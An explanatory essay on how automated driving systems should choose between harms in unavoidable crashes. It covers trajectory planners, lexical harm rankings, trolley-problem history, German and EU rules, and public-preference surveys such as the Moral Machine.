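# How self-driving cars should decide when harm cannot be avoided: priority rules, the necessity defence and cooperation

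## What an unavoidable-harm decision is

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with no human at the controls, using hardware and software that engineers call the automated driving system. On rare occasions, every manoeuvre available to the car may be one that will probably hurt someone or damage something. The software must still send some command to the steering and the brakes, and that command determines who or what the car hits. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), an article on the ethics and engineering of such crashes, cites a literature review that traces research on how to handle these situations back to about 2014.

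Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about which rule should produce the command. Some would rank human life above property and then count the people on each side. Others would have the car brake in its lane whatever lies ahead, or copy the priorities of human drivers. Timing also raises a legal question, because a manufacturer that writes the rule chooses months or years before anyone is in danger, whereas the people in the classic criminal cases chose in the middle of an emergency.

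### The two conditions

In an unavoidable-harm case, at least one person will be killed or injured whatever the car does, and the car can choose who. If a truck runs a red light and rams a stationary robotaxi, someone may well get hurt, but this is not an unavoidable-harm case because the robotaxi had no choice. A car that can swerve onto an empty verge is not in one either, because its choice is not between victims.

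Read strictly, the conditions cover only harm to people. It is useful to widen them slightly to include any case where every available manoeuvre will probably harm a person or a thing, and the manoeuvres differ in whom or what they harm. The wider conditions cover the choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a parked car, which is about the easiest case for a rule to decide.

Whether harm is unavoidable also depends on which moment we consider. Suppose a car drives fast past a row of delivery vans and a child runs out from between them. The car may have no harmless option at that moment, but three seconds earlier it could have slowed down. The crash results from a lack of caution, so the remedy is to drive more slowly near places where people may be hidden, rather than to improve the rule for choosing between victims.

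Ordinary driving also shifts small risks between people all the time. When a car overtakes a cyclist, each extra half-metre of room makes the cyclist safer but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. This is not an unavoidable-harm case, because probably nobody will get hurt either way, even though thousands of such adjustments together affect who carries the risk.

### How the car picks a path

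The driving software runs in a loop, several times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) collect data about the surroundings. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" or "car". Prediction software estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each.

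The trajectory planner runs next and is the part that matters most for the ethics. It generates paths and speeds that the car could physically follow, discards those that break fixed limits, and scores the rest. In a common design, the score is a sum of penalties for actions such as passing close to an object, leaving the lane, or braking harshly. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total, and a controller converts it into a steering angle and brake pressure. The loop starts again with fresh data a fraction of a second later.

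In a design like this, the penalties determine the choice, so nobody has to write code that specifies a victim. If the penalty for leaving the lane is high enough, the car will brake and stay in its lane. If the penalty for hitting pedestrians grows with each pedestrian, the car will tend to steer away from a group and towards a single person. Some newer systems replace several of these steps with one neural network that developers train on recorded driving. The priorities then depend on the training data and on whatever behaviour the developers rewarded, which makes them harder to identify.

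The planner can weigh only the information it gets from the perception software, and Hölzer thinks the ethical debate has been too optimistic about what that software can detect. Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status. They also cannot always determine how many people are present, because one pedestrian may stand behind another. Children are harder to detect because sensors pick up small objects less well. Other errors come from training data with too few examples of certain groups. Developers' tests can miss these problems, since a good average score can hide poor detection of some groups, such as people with darker skin. A rule that spares the young over the old therefore has no reliable input, while a rule based on the number of people has a usable input that will sometimes be wrong.

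### The standard case

A worked example makes the rules easier to compare. A driverless car with one passenger is travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) when three pedestrians step into its lane 20 m ahead. A fourth person is standing on the pavement beside the road. The automated driving system needs 0.2 seconds to react, after which the car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at up to 6 m/s². These figures are assumed, but they are reasonable for a modern car on a dry road.

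Take full braking first. The car covers 3.9 m during the reaction time, which leaves 16.1 m. Its speed v at the end of that distance follows from the usual formula for steady braking:

v² = 19.44² − 2 × 8 × 16.1 ≈ 120, so v ≈ 11 m/s

The car therefore hits the three pedestrians at about 40 km/h. To stop completely it would have needed about 27.5 m.

Now suppose the car steers without braking. It covers the same 16.1 m in 0.83 seconds while moving sideways by ½ × 6 × 0.83², or about 2 m. That is roughly the width of a car, enough to clear the group and put the car on the pavement, where it strikes the fourth person at about 70 km/h. This person is uninvolved, in the sense that they would be harmed only if the car steered towards them.

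In a variant, an empty parked car stands where the fourth person stood. Steering into it endangers only the occupant of the self-driving car.

| Manoeuvre | Who or what the car hits | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking in lane | Three pedestrians | About 40 km/h |
| Steering without braking | One uninvolved pedestrian | About 70 km/h |
| Steering without braking (variant) | An empty parked car, with one occupant at risk | About 70 km/h |

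The example involves different impact speeds as well as different numbers of people. If the car steers, it hits one person much faster than it would hit the three if it braked. It also arrives with about three times the energy, because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. Estimating how likely each person is to die therefore requires injury statistics. A real planner would also consider combining braking and steering within the limits of the tyres' grip, and some combinations would bring the car to the pavement at a lower speed. The standard case excludes these combinations to leave only two options.

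Small changes to the numbers remove the dilemma. At 58 km/h the same car would have stopped just short of the group, so anyone who thinks 70 was too fast for that street will see a failure of caution. The standard case takes the speed as given and concerns what the software should do once the pedestrians appear. Reaction time matters as much, and the automated system has a choice to make partly because it reacts quickly. A human driver who needed a full second to respond would cover 19.4 of the 20 metres before braking, and would hit the group at nearly full speed without having chosen anything.

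### From Kohler's motorist to the trolley problem

Lawyers were discussing a version of this example a century before robotaxis. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a motorist who can no longer stop in the distance available. The motorist can only steer right or left, and the people in front cannot step aside. Hans Welzel, another German criminal lawyer, moved the problem to the railway in 1951. In Welzel's version a freight train heads for a full passenger train standing on the line, and a switchman diverts it to a siding, where it kills a group of track workers. (German lawyers generally hold that the switchman acts unlawfully, though many would excuse him.)

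In a 1967 essay on abortion, the English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a riot and save five hostages only by having an innocent person executed. In both cases, one person would die instead of five. Foot wanted to know why most people accept the driver steering towards the one man but are appalled by the judge ordering the execution.

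A traditional answer is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee as a side effect of doing good, but may not use the harm as a means. The judge's plan requires the innocent person's death, while the driver does not need anyone to be on the second track. Foot came to think that this distinction plays only a minor part, and proposed instead that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The judge would break a duty not to kill in order to help others. The driver will kill someone on either track, so two duties not to kill conflict, and the driver may choose the lesser harm.

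The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, challenged Foot's reasoning in 1985 by changing the case slightly. A bystander, rather than the driver, stands at a switch and can divert the trolley from five people to one. By Foot's reasoning, the bystander should leave the switch alone, because he would kill nobody by doing nothing but would kill one person by pulling it. Thomson nevertheless thought it permissible to pull the switch. Yet it seemed plainly wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, although this would also kill one person to save five. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is to explain why those two judgements differ. Philosophers have not agreed on an explanation, and Hölzer points out that Thomson eventually gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

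This history affects how much trolley cases can help people write rules for cars. In *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, the French philosopher Kevin Ladd (2021) argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that Foot never meant it as one. On his account, the questions behind it concern the coherence of our ethical judgements, whether they can be true, and the analysis of action. That seems right about Foot, who took the driver's answer as given and used it to clarify harder cases. Surveys that ask people whom a car should hit use similar scenarios but don't address the questions Foot was exploring.

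Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose 2025 book on these dilemmas Hölzer reviews, still see a close analogy with trolley cases. They liken a car that swerves to save a larger group to Thomson's bystander. One could as easily liken it to Foot's driver, because the car is itself about to kill someone. The choice matters because, under Foot's principle, the driver may steer towards the one person but the bystander may not. Paulo and Kirchmair also defend the artificial certainty of trolley cases, arguing that it isolates the moral issue. Hölzer replies that a book of practical recommendations cannot set aside probabilities and degrees of injury, because a planner works almost entirely with these.

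### Whether such cases occur

Some industry insiders think the whole discussion rests on a mistake. David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, called the trolley problem for self-driving cars a myth in an August 2026 interview on the French motoring site Caradisiac, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He claimed that a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up in a situation where it is unable to prevent an accident. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) had already objected that developers teach these cars to avoid harm altogether, and that coverage of far-fetched dilemmas may feed public distrust.

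Engineers often defend this position by appealing to defensive driving. They argue that a car should not need to choose between victims if it obeys traffic law, keeps its distance and always drives slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it can see is clear. In the standard case, they argue, a well-designed car would have been travelling at less than 59 km/h.

This is a sound design goal, but it is hard to guarantee because the car can act only on what it can see and control. A person can step off the kerb 5 m ahead, or an oncoming driver can cross the centre line. To rule out every such event, a car would have to crawl past each parked van and each pedestrian near a kerb. Hölzer expects automated and human-driven cars to share the road for decades, with human drivers behaving unpredictably throughout.

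The guarantee also assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway on 5 November 2026, and that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later. Waymo says there was no collision and nobody was hurt. But a car that fails to recognise a closure can also misjudge which stretch of road is clear.

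Waymo's driverless cars have a very good crash record, but they still have crashes that injure people. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or worse and 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. If 841 is 82% of the number human drivers would have had, Waymo's cars still had roughly 185 injury crashes, or one about every 1.5 million miles. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child, an incident that Defant (2026) lists in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, an essay largely favourable to the technology. Waymo has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone, according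 to Wilson (2025) in *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from earlier years may not reflect its current cars. Comparing them with human drivers is also laborious, because companies must report even trivial contacts, which human drivers often leave unreported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, explains this difficulty in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers adjusted for the difference and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, using data from 2021 to 2024, TechSpot reports. That gap is smaller than the one Waymo reports and covers a broader class of crash,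 but Waymo's crash rate is still lower.

None of this shows how often a planner had to choose between two harmful options. A crash meets the first condition of the definition but may not meet the second. The journalist Kai Williams reviewed 45 Waymo crashes from a six-month period, each with a reported injury or an inflated airbag, and told Car Curious that in many of them another car had rear-ended a Waymo stopped at an intersection. Most of these accounts come from Waymo alone, but if they are broadly accurate, a good share of these crashes involved no choice by the planner. Deaths are rarer still. At the average American rate that Defant gives, 1.19 per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even Waymo's record is short for judging the worst cases.

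Twohig should therefore probably have said "rarely" rather than "never". Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* took roughly this position when fully automated cars were still a prospect. It accepted that automated vehicles will eventually kill people but denied that deciding whom to kill is a paramount challenge for them. Its author recalled a working group that had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to automated driving, which does seem out of proportion. But a car's planner returns a trajectory in every cycle, so the car will do something in the standard case even if its developer dismissed that case as unrealistic.

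## Ranking life above health and health above property

Most people would want a self-driving car to hit an empty parked car rather than three pedestrians. The simplest rule that gives this answer ranks classes of harm, with death worse than injury and injury worse than damage to property. In its strict form, any amount of harm in a higher class outweighs any amount in a lower one. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "bad" because a comes before b, and later letters count only when the earlier ones are the same.

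### The ranking as an algorithm

Suppose the trajectory planner has a set T of candidate trajectories and has estimated three numbers for each trajectory t: the risk to life L(t), the harm to health H(t) and the damage to property P(t). It then filters the set three times:

T₁ = the trajectories in T with the lowest L

T₂ = the trajectories in T₁ with the lowest H

T₃ = the trajectories in T₂ with the lowest P

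The car follows a trajectory from T₃. If several remain, the rule is indifferent between them. Mathematicians call this procedure lexicographic minimisation.

One natural choice for L is the expected number of deaths, which the planner gets by adding up each person's probability of dying. For the standard case, assume that a pedestrian dies in 5% of impacts at 40 km/h and 40% of impacts at 70 km/h, which is roughly in line with crash studies. In the variant, the car pushes the parked car forward. If the two cars weigh about the same, the occupant's speed changes by only about 35 km/h, so assume that an occupant wearing a seat belt has a 1% chance of dying.

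| Manoeuvre | People at risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking in lane | Three pedestrians, 5% each | 0.15 |
| Steering onto the pavement | One uninvolved pedestrian, 40% | 0.40 |
| Steering into the parked car (variant) | One occupant, 1% | 0.01 |

The car brakes in the standard case, because 0.15 is less than 0.40, and steers in the variant, because 0.01 is less than 0.15. In both cases the first filter leaves only one trajectory, so the planner never evaluates injuries or the cost of the parked car.

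The answer in the standard case depends heavily on how L is defined. If L were the number of people struck, the planner would compare three with one and steer onto the pavement. If L only recorded whether anybody's life was in danger, the two manoeuvres would tie and the planner would compare injuries instead. A ranking of life, health and property therefore gives little guidance on choosing between people, including on whether numbers should count at all.

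Even the variant is more complicated than "people before property". The car may steer into the parked car because its own occupant is well protected. If the occupant's chance of dying rose above 15%, perhaps because they were not wearing a seat belt, the car would stay in its lane under the same ranking.

### Goodall's rules

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, proposed an early version of the ranking in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). He knew of no published research on how highly automated cars should crash. He suggested starting with a few widely accepted rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and the car should give priority to protecting vulnerable road users. He wanted developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to agree on the rules openly, so that carmakers could not quietly build in extra protection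 for their own customers.

Goodall expected the rules to leave gaps. To choose between two options with similar injuries, he suggested a separate safety metric, perhaps based at first on the value-of-life estimates that doctors use in decisions such as choosing transplant recipients. Where the rules conflicted or gave no answer, he proposed that the car "brake and evade".

The rule about vulnerable road users is hard to combine with the other two because it concerns who suffers the harm, while they concern how bad the harm is. Suppose the car must either break a cyclist's leg or let its occupant die. The preference for injury over death favours hitting the cyclist, but "vulnerable users foremost" seems to forbid it. The fallback, "brake and evade", would then apply, but it doesn't always help, because in the standard case the car can only do one or the other and the rule doesn't specify which.

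Goodall meant the ranking as the first of three phases. In the second, a neural network would learn from crashes that people had scored as more or less ethical, with the original rules as limits. In the third, the system would have to explain its decisions in ordinary language.

### Lexical order inside a controller

Control engineers can build a strict ranking into model predictive control, a common technique in which the controller plans a few seconds ahead, carries out only the start of the plan and then recalculates. The controller first finds the lowest achievable risk to life, L*. It then minimises injury on the condition that the risk to life, L(t), does not exceed L*. Finally, it minimises property damage while keeping both risk to life and injury within the limits already found. Each extra class of harm adds another optimisation to a cycle that lasts a fraction of a second.

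The technique works for any ordered list. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a framework that ranks road users instead of harms and reduces collision risk for each group in descending order. If pedestrians are at the top of that list, the car in the variant steers into the parked car even when its occupant has a 50% chance of dying, whereas a ranking of harms would make it brake. Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), at the University of Sheffield, made the order adjustable. Their system for unavoidable collisions ranks eight ethical concerns differently for each of six ethical theories. An inspector therefore needs to know what a "lexicographic" planner ranks, and in what order, to predict much about what the car will do.

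Another approach avoids solving a series of problems. *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes a rulebook, which lists driving rules in order of importance, and replaces it with a single function whose ranking of decisions comes ever closer to the strict order. It also adds two algorithms that search for decisions satisfying as many of the important rules as possible. In a couple of practical examples, both algorithms found such decisions even where other methods did not. This is encouraging for the engineering, but so few examples can't show how well the method works in ordinary traffic.

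### Animals and the car itself

Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving put animals in the lowest class, alongside property. It wrote in its 2017 report that a car should accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The car itself also belongs in this class, so it should accept even severe damage to itself to avoid a minor injury to a person. Few people object to this part of the ranking, and the criminal-law defence of necessity often covers someone who damages property to save a life.

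Choices within the property class are harder. If the planner measures damage in money, it will steer towards the cheaper of two vehicles, as Goodall pointed out, and owners of old cars will bear more of the crashes. A stray dog has no market price, so the car would run it over to avoid damaging a wing mirror. Ranking animals between health and property creates the opposite problem, because the car would drive through a shop window to spare a pigeon. Hitting a moose can kill the people in the car, so that risk belongs in the class for human life.

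Braking hard for a dog slightly raises the chance that the vehicle behind will hit the car and injure someone. Under a strict ranking, the car may not take that extra risk, however small, to spare the dog.

### A small risk of death against a certain injury

The general problem with this ranking is that even a small risk of death outweighs certain severe injury. Suppose option X carries a 0.1% risk of one death and no other harm, while option Y is certain to cause two severe spinal injuries that are not life-threatening. Then L(X) = 0.001 and L(Y) = 0, so the planner picks Y.

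A rule that always puts life before health is hard to defend. Suppose a car must choose between two options, X and Y. Under X, Anna has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying and Ben is safe. Under Y, both certainly suffer spinal injuries. Ben would certainly choose X, and Anna very probably would too, since people accept surgery with comparable risks to avoid paralysis. The rule would still require Y, against the wishes of both.

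The problem is worse because the software can rarely rule out that a person is present. If a cardboard box in the road has a one-in-a-million chance of hiding a child, a strict ranking would have the car drive through a row of parked bicycles to avoid it. Goodall noticed a similar problem in Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. A car that applied this law literally might never leave the driveway, since entering traffic always carries some risk.

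If the ranking applies only to outcomes, with any death worse than any injury, it can be used to judge a crash afterwards. It is not enough for planning, because a planner has to choose using only the probabilities of those outcomes. In an example that Goodall adapts from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one, or try to squeeze past, which will probably end in a severe crash but might avoid any collision if the bus swings back. "Injury before death" does not order these options until somebody decides how probable a death must be before it counts.

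### Thresholds and weights

One fix is to ignore very small risks. If the planner treats every risk of death below 0.2% as zero, X and Y tie on life and X wins on injuries. But a 0.21% risk of death would then outweigh any number of spinal injuries, while a 0.19% risk would count for nothing. Small risks also add up. A fleet that chose X a thousand times would kill one person on average, even though its software treated the risk as zero each time.

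Engineers may prefer to ignore small differences between risks, because two estimates almost never match exactly. Without some tolerance, a planner that compares 0.15000 with 0.15001 expected deaths would hardly ever get as far as injuries or property. But tolerances can produce circular preferences. Suppose the planner ignores differences in the risk of death of up to 0.2 percentage points and has three options:

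| Option | Risk of one death | People who certainly break a leg |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 3 |
| B | 0.15% | 2 |
| C | 0.30% | 1 |

B ranks above A because the two tie on life and fewer people break a leg under B. C ranks above B for the same reason. But A ranks above C because they differ in risk to life by 0.3 points, which is too large to ignore. Each option therefore ranks below another, so the planner has no best choice.

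The planner can avoid the circle by comparing every option with the safest one available. It keeps A and B, which are within 0.2 points of zero, drops C, and chooses B. But if a wall makes A impossible, B becomes the safest option, C is now within the tolerance, and the planner switches to C. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though the car would not have chosen A. An engineer would struggle to explain in court why the availability of A should decide who breaks a leg.

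The other repair drops the strict order and adds everything up, with a weight for each kind of harm:

total harm = w₁ × L + w₂ × H + w₃ × P

If H is the expected number of severe spinal injuries, X scores 0.001 × w₁ and Y scores 2 × w₂. The planner then chooses X unless one death is given more weight than 2,000 severe spinal injuries. A small change in a risk produces only a small change in the score, and the preferences cannot form a cycle.

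When harms are weighted rather than strictly ranked, enough property damage can outweigh a risk to life. If a death counts as €10 million of damage, a 0.1% risk of death counts as €10,000, so the planner would expose a pedestrian to that risk rather than destroy a parked car worth €15,000. Many people who support the ranking would do so to prevent such choices.

Giving life a higher weight reduces this problem but brings back the earlier one, because the planner chooses Y again once a death outweighs 2,000 spinal injuries. The single function for rulebooks has the same difficulty, since the more closely it approximates the strict order, the closer it comes to that order's answer about X and Y. The function makes the ranking easier to compute but does not resolve the moral objection.

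Combining the two repairs looks more defensible than using either alone. Death and paralysis are both grave harms, and people do trade a small chance of one against a large chance of the other. Property is different because money can usually replace it. A planner could therefore weigh deaths against injuries but count property only when the remaining risk to people is negligible. It would still need a threshold for "negligible", but a badly chosen one would do less damage there than between death and injury. *Learning to Drive Ethically* describes a planner that combines both repairs by weighting several ethical measures, one of which is a bound on personal risk.

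Comparing injuries also requires numbers. Hölzer asks how the law should weigh injuries of different severity, and a ranking with a single class called "health" does not answer that question. Giving each grade of severity its own class would recreate the X and Y problem at every step, because a tiny chance of a lost leg would outweigh any number of certain broken arms.

### What the law ranks

Germany wrote a ranking into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. Section 1e requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

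1. The design of the system must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take account of how important those interests are, and the protection of human life has the highest priority. ("Legal interests" are things the law protects, such as life, health and property.)
3. If the unavoidable alternatives endanger human lives, the system may not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

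The parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2023), lists the equipment in section 1e among the conditions for an operating permit. A manufacturer therefore has to comply with the ranking before the car carries anyone, whereas a human driver usually faces criminal law only after a crash.

The statute is less specific than the algorithm: it puts life first but does not expressly rank health above property, although a system that takes account of "importance" presumably must do so. It also does not specify whether the priority of life is strict. In the choice between X and Y, that priority favours Y, while the duty to reduce harm favours X, and both readings seem arguable.

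Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that the law provides some useful elements but avoids comprehensively regulating moral dilemmas, such as when a car must hit either two people or three. He traces the law to the Ethics Commission's report and thinks the law falls short as a model for Europe or the United States.

The European Union followed in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the regulation sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and the whole framework is still changing. The regulation contains a similar ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, and under it protecting people outside the vehicle must not come second to protecting those inside. Both provisions concern choices between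 people, so neither covers a choice between hitting a person and hitting an object.

UN Regulation 157 sets conditions instead of a ranking. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which require a human to be ready to take over. As Hölzer explains, a car using such a system may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for occupants and other road users. The swerve must also not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path, or force a vehicle in the target lane to brake more sharply than is manageable.

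The German and UN rules appear to conflict in the variant of the standard case, although Hölzer thinks they converge because both aim to minimise harm. A parked car is a vehicle, so on a literal reading the UN rule forbids steering into it, even to save three pedestrians. The German ranking appears to favour steering into the car. The rules apply to different levels of automation, but Hölzer argues that this distinction hardly matters moments before a crash, when no human could take over in time.

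### Laws for human readers

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025) argue in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans* that the German and EU rules are too incomplete and vague for an engineer to turn into software. They describe three traffic scenarios in which ethical, legal and practical claims conflict, and analyse what the law would expect of the car in each. In their view, the law ignores that these cars make decisions using imperfect perception and probabilistic predictions. The rules are written in abstract language for human interpreters, but a car's planning software needs numbers and logical conditions.

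Programmers could implement the phrase "the protection of human life has the highest priority" in different ways. One could use a strict filter on expected deaths, another a filter that ignores risks below 0.2%, and a third a very large weight. Each could say in good faith that the program gives life the highest priority. Yet the strict filter chooses Y, the filter with the threshold chooses X, and the weighted planner's choice depends on the size of the weight. The statute does not specify which implementation is right or how sure the software must be that an object is a person.

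Somebody has to fill these gaps before the car can drive. If regulators leave them open, manufacturers will fill them, which Sütfeld and colleagues consider unacceptable because the choices have serious consequences for public safety. They conclude that the rules, as written, fail to guide or limit the behaviour of automated vehicles "in any meaningful way".

That goes a little too far, because the German law does exclude some programs, such as one that would knowingly run over a pedestrian to save the car's paintwork. Legislators also use vague standards like "reasonable care" on purpose and let courts work out the details. Hölzer notes that Paulo and Kirchmair themselves want regulation to leave engineers enough room to find good technical solutions.

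The objection still holds for the hard cases. Courts usually clarify a vague standard after someone has been hurt. A human driver can get by without a precise standard until then, but a planner has to use some threshold or weight from its first trip. A regulator could leave the planner's design to engineers and still publish the maximum risk to a person that a car may accept to save property.

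## Choosing between people: numbers, personal traits and fault

A planner that puts life first may still have to choose between lives. In the standard case the car brakes because 0.15 expected deaths are fewer than 0.40, but the figure for braking is lower only because the impact in the lane is much slower. To test numbers alone, suppose the brakes fail. The car will hit either the three pedestrians or the person on the pavement at about 70 km/h, with a 40% chance of killing each person it hits. Staying in lane now means 1.2 expected deaths, and steering means 0.4.

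### Whether more people count for more

The argument for saving the greater number starts from the idea that every life has the same value. Each additional death is as bad as the first, so three deaths are worse than one. If a car can bring about the less bad outcome, it should do so unless something else forbids it. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare, accept this argument, as do many non-utilitarians.

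The American philosopher John Taurek rejected it in a 1977 article, "Should the Numbers Count?". He imagined owning a drug that could save either David, who needs the whole dose, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek thought he could give the drug to David if David were a friend. If all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance. He reasoned that a loss is always somebody's loss, and that each person would lose only his own life, so nobody would lose five lives. He argued likewise that many people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine that anyone feels.

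A car that followed Taurek would toss a coin when its brakes failed. Each of the four people would face a 20% chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.8, twice the number if the car always steered.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have answered Taurek without adding lives together. Suppose one person stands on each side, so a coin toss is fair, and then a second person joins the left-hand side. If the car still tosses the coin, the newcomer can object that her life made no difference to the decision, when her presence ought to break the tie. A defender of Taurek can reply that the coin gives her the same chance as everyone else, which is one way of counting her. A lottery weighted three to one in favour of the larger group would partly satisfy both views, but it would add 0.6 expected deaths.

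Taurek's view is less plausible for a car than for the owner of a drug. The owner may want to save a friend, but a manufacturer writes its rule for strangers, so it could follow Taurek only by letting a coin toss decide whom the car spares. Few road users would want to double the average risk just to spread it evenly.

But everyone in Taurek's example needs rescuing, whereas the person on the pavement is safe unless the car steers towards them. So someone can accept that numbers count and still object to hitting this person. The case for counting people is clearest when all four are standing in the lane, three on the left and one on the right, and the car must hit one side or the other.

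### Leben's maximin rule

In 2017 the American philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm that protects the worst-off person instead of the greatest number. He took the idea from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Leben applied the question to a crash. People who did not know whether they would be the passenger, the cyclist or the child would, he argued, guard against the worst position. The resulting rule is called maximin, and the planner applies it in four steps:

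1. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. Find the lowest of those chances for each manoeuvre.
3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If two manoeuvres tie, compare the next-lowest chances, and so on.

In the original standard case, the lowest chance of survival is 95% if the car brakes and 60% if it steers, so the car brakes. If the brakes fail, the lowest chance is 60% whether the car stays in lane or steers. The next-lowest chance is also 60% if it stays in lane but close to 100% if it steers, so the car steers. The number of people at risk therefore matters as a tie-breaker, much as it does for Kamm and Scanlon.

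The tie is fragile, though. If the person on the pavement had a 59% chance of survival instead of 60%, the car would hit the three pedestrians, and it would do the same if there were thirty of them. A choice between two other manoeuvres, each endangering the same four people, makes the difficulty plainer:

| Manoeuvre | Chances of survival | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
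| Second | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Maximin selects the second manoeuvre because its lowest chance of survival is 0.3, compared with 0.2 for the first. One person's chance rises by 0.1, and the other three people's chances each fall by 0.6. Over a hundred such crashes, about 170 more people would die than under the first manoeuvre.

People in Rawls's position would probably not choose this. The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that someone with an equal chance of being anybody should maximise the average outcome. That person's chance of survival would be 72.5% under the first manoeuvre and 30% under the second. They would prefer the second only if they were so cautious that they cared only about the worst position.

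Even someone who agrees with Taurek that different people's losses cannot be added together has a reason to choose the first manoeuvre. The person with the lowest chance can complain of losing 0.1 under the first manoeuvre, while each of the others can complain of losing 0.6 under the second. Comparing the four people's complaints one at a time favours the first manoeuvre, because the largest complaint against it is smaller.

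Leben was right to worry that a planner which only counts survivors may put nearly all the danger on one person. A milder rule could give extra weight to people with poor chances of survival without giving them absolute priority. For example, the planner could add up the square roots of everyone's chances, so that an improvement counts for more when a person's chance is lower. The first manoeuvre would then score about 3.3 and the second about 2.2.

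### What the Moral Machine measured

The largest attempt to find out what the public would choose is the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. According to *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024), visitors judged 13 scenarios in each round. Each scenario showed two possible crashes, and the visitor chose which one the car should have. In one example, the car kills a child if it stays on course and two women if it swerves. The team gathered about 40 million decisions in ten languages from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

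Each scenario varied at least two of nine factors, and the researchers used respondents' choices to estimate the influence of each factor separately. They measured influence as a difference in probability. For example, a value of 0.5 for age would mean that respondents spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

| Respondents tended to spare | Over | Difference in probability |
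|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More people | Fewer people | 0.51 |
| Younger people | Older people | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of high status | People of low status | 0.35 |
| Fit people | Unfit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
| People hit only if the car swerves | People in the car's path | 0.06 |

The preference for sparing young people was much weaker in a cluster of far eastern countries than elsewhere, and the preference for sparing people of high status varied with a country's economic inequality. Awad and colleagues did not want to turn the results directly into rules, but they argued that policymakers should at least know about them, because citizens might otherwise reject the cars.

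A manufacturer that followed the table would give youth almost as much weight as numbers, and would rank an executive above a homeless person. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Goodall objected that respondents had suggested some unethical actions, such as putting dogs before criminals. Hölzer reports that Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists behind the experiment, said the team included social status to show the limits of using such surveys for policy.

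### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine website didn't let visitors ignore a trait, so someone who thought sex irrelevant still had to choose between killing the man and killing the woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this design had produced some of the preferences it appeared to reveal. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and asked them general questions about how to program cars. About half had to choose between two groups, as in the Moral Machine, while the rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

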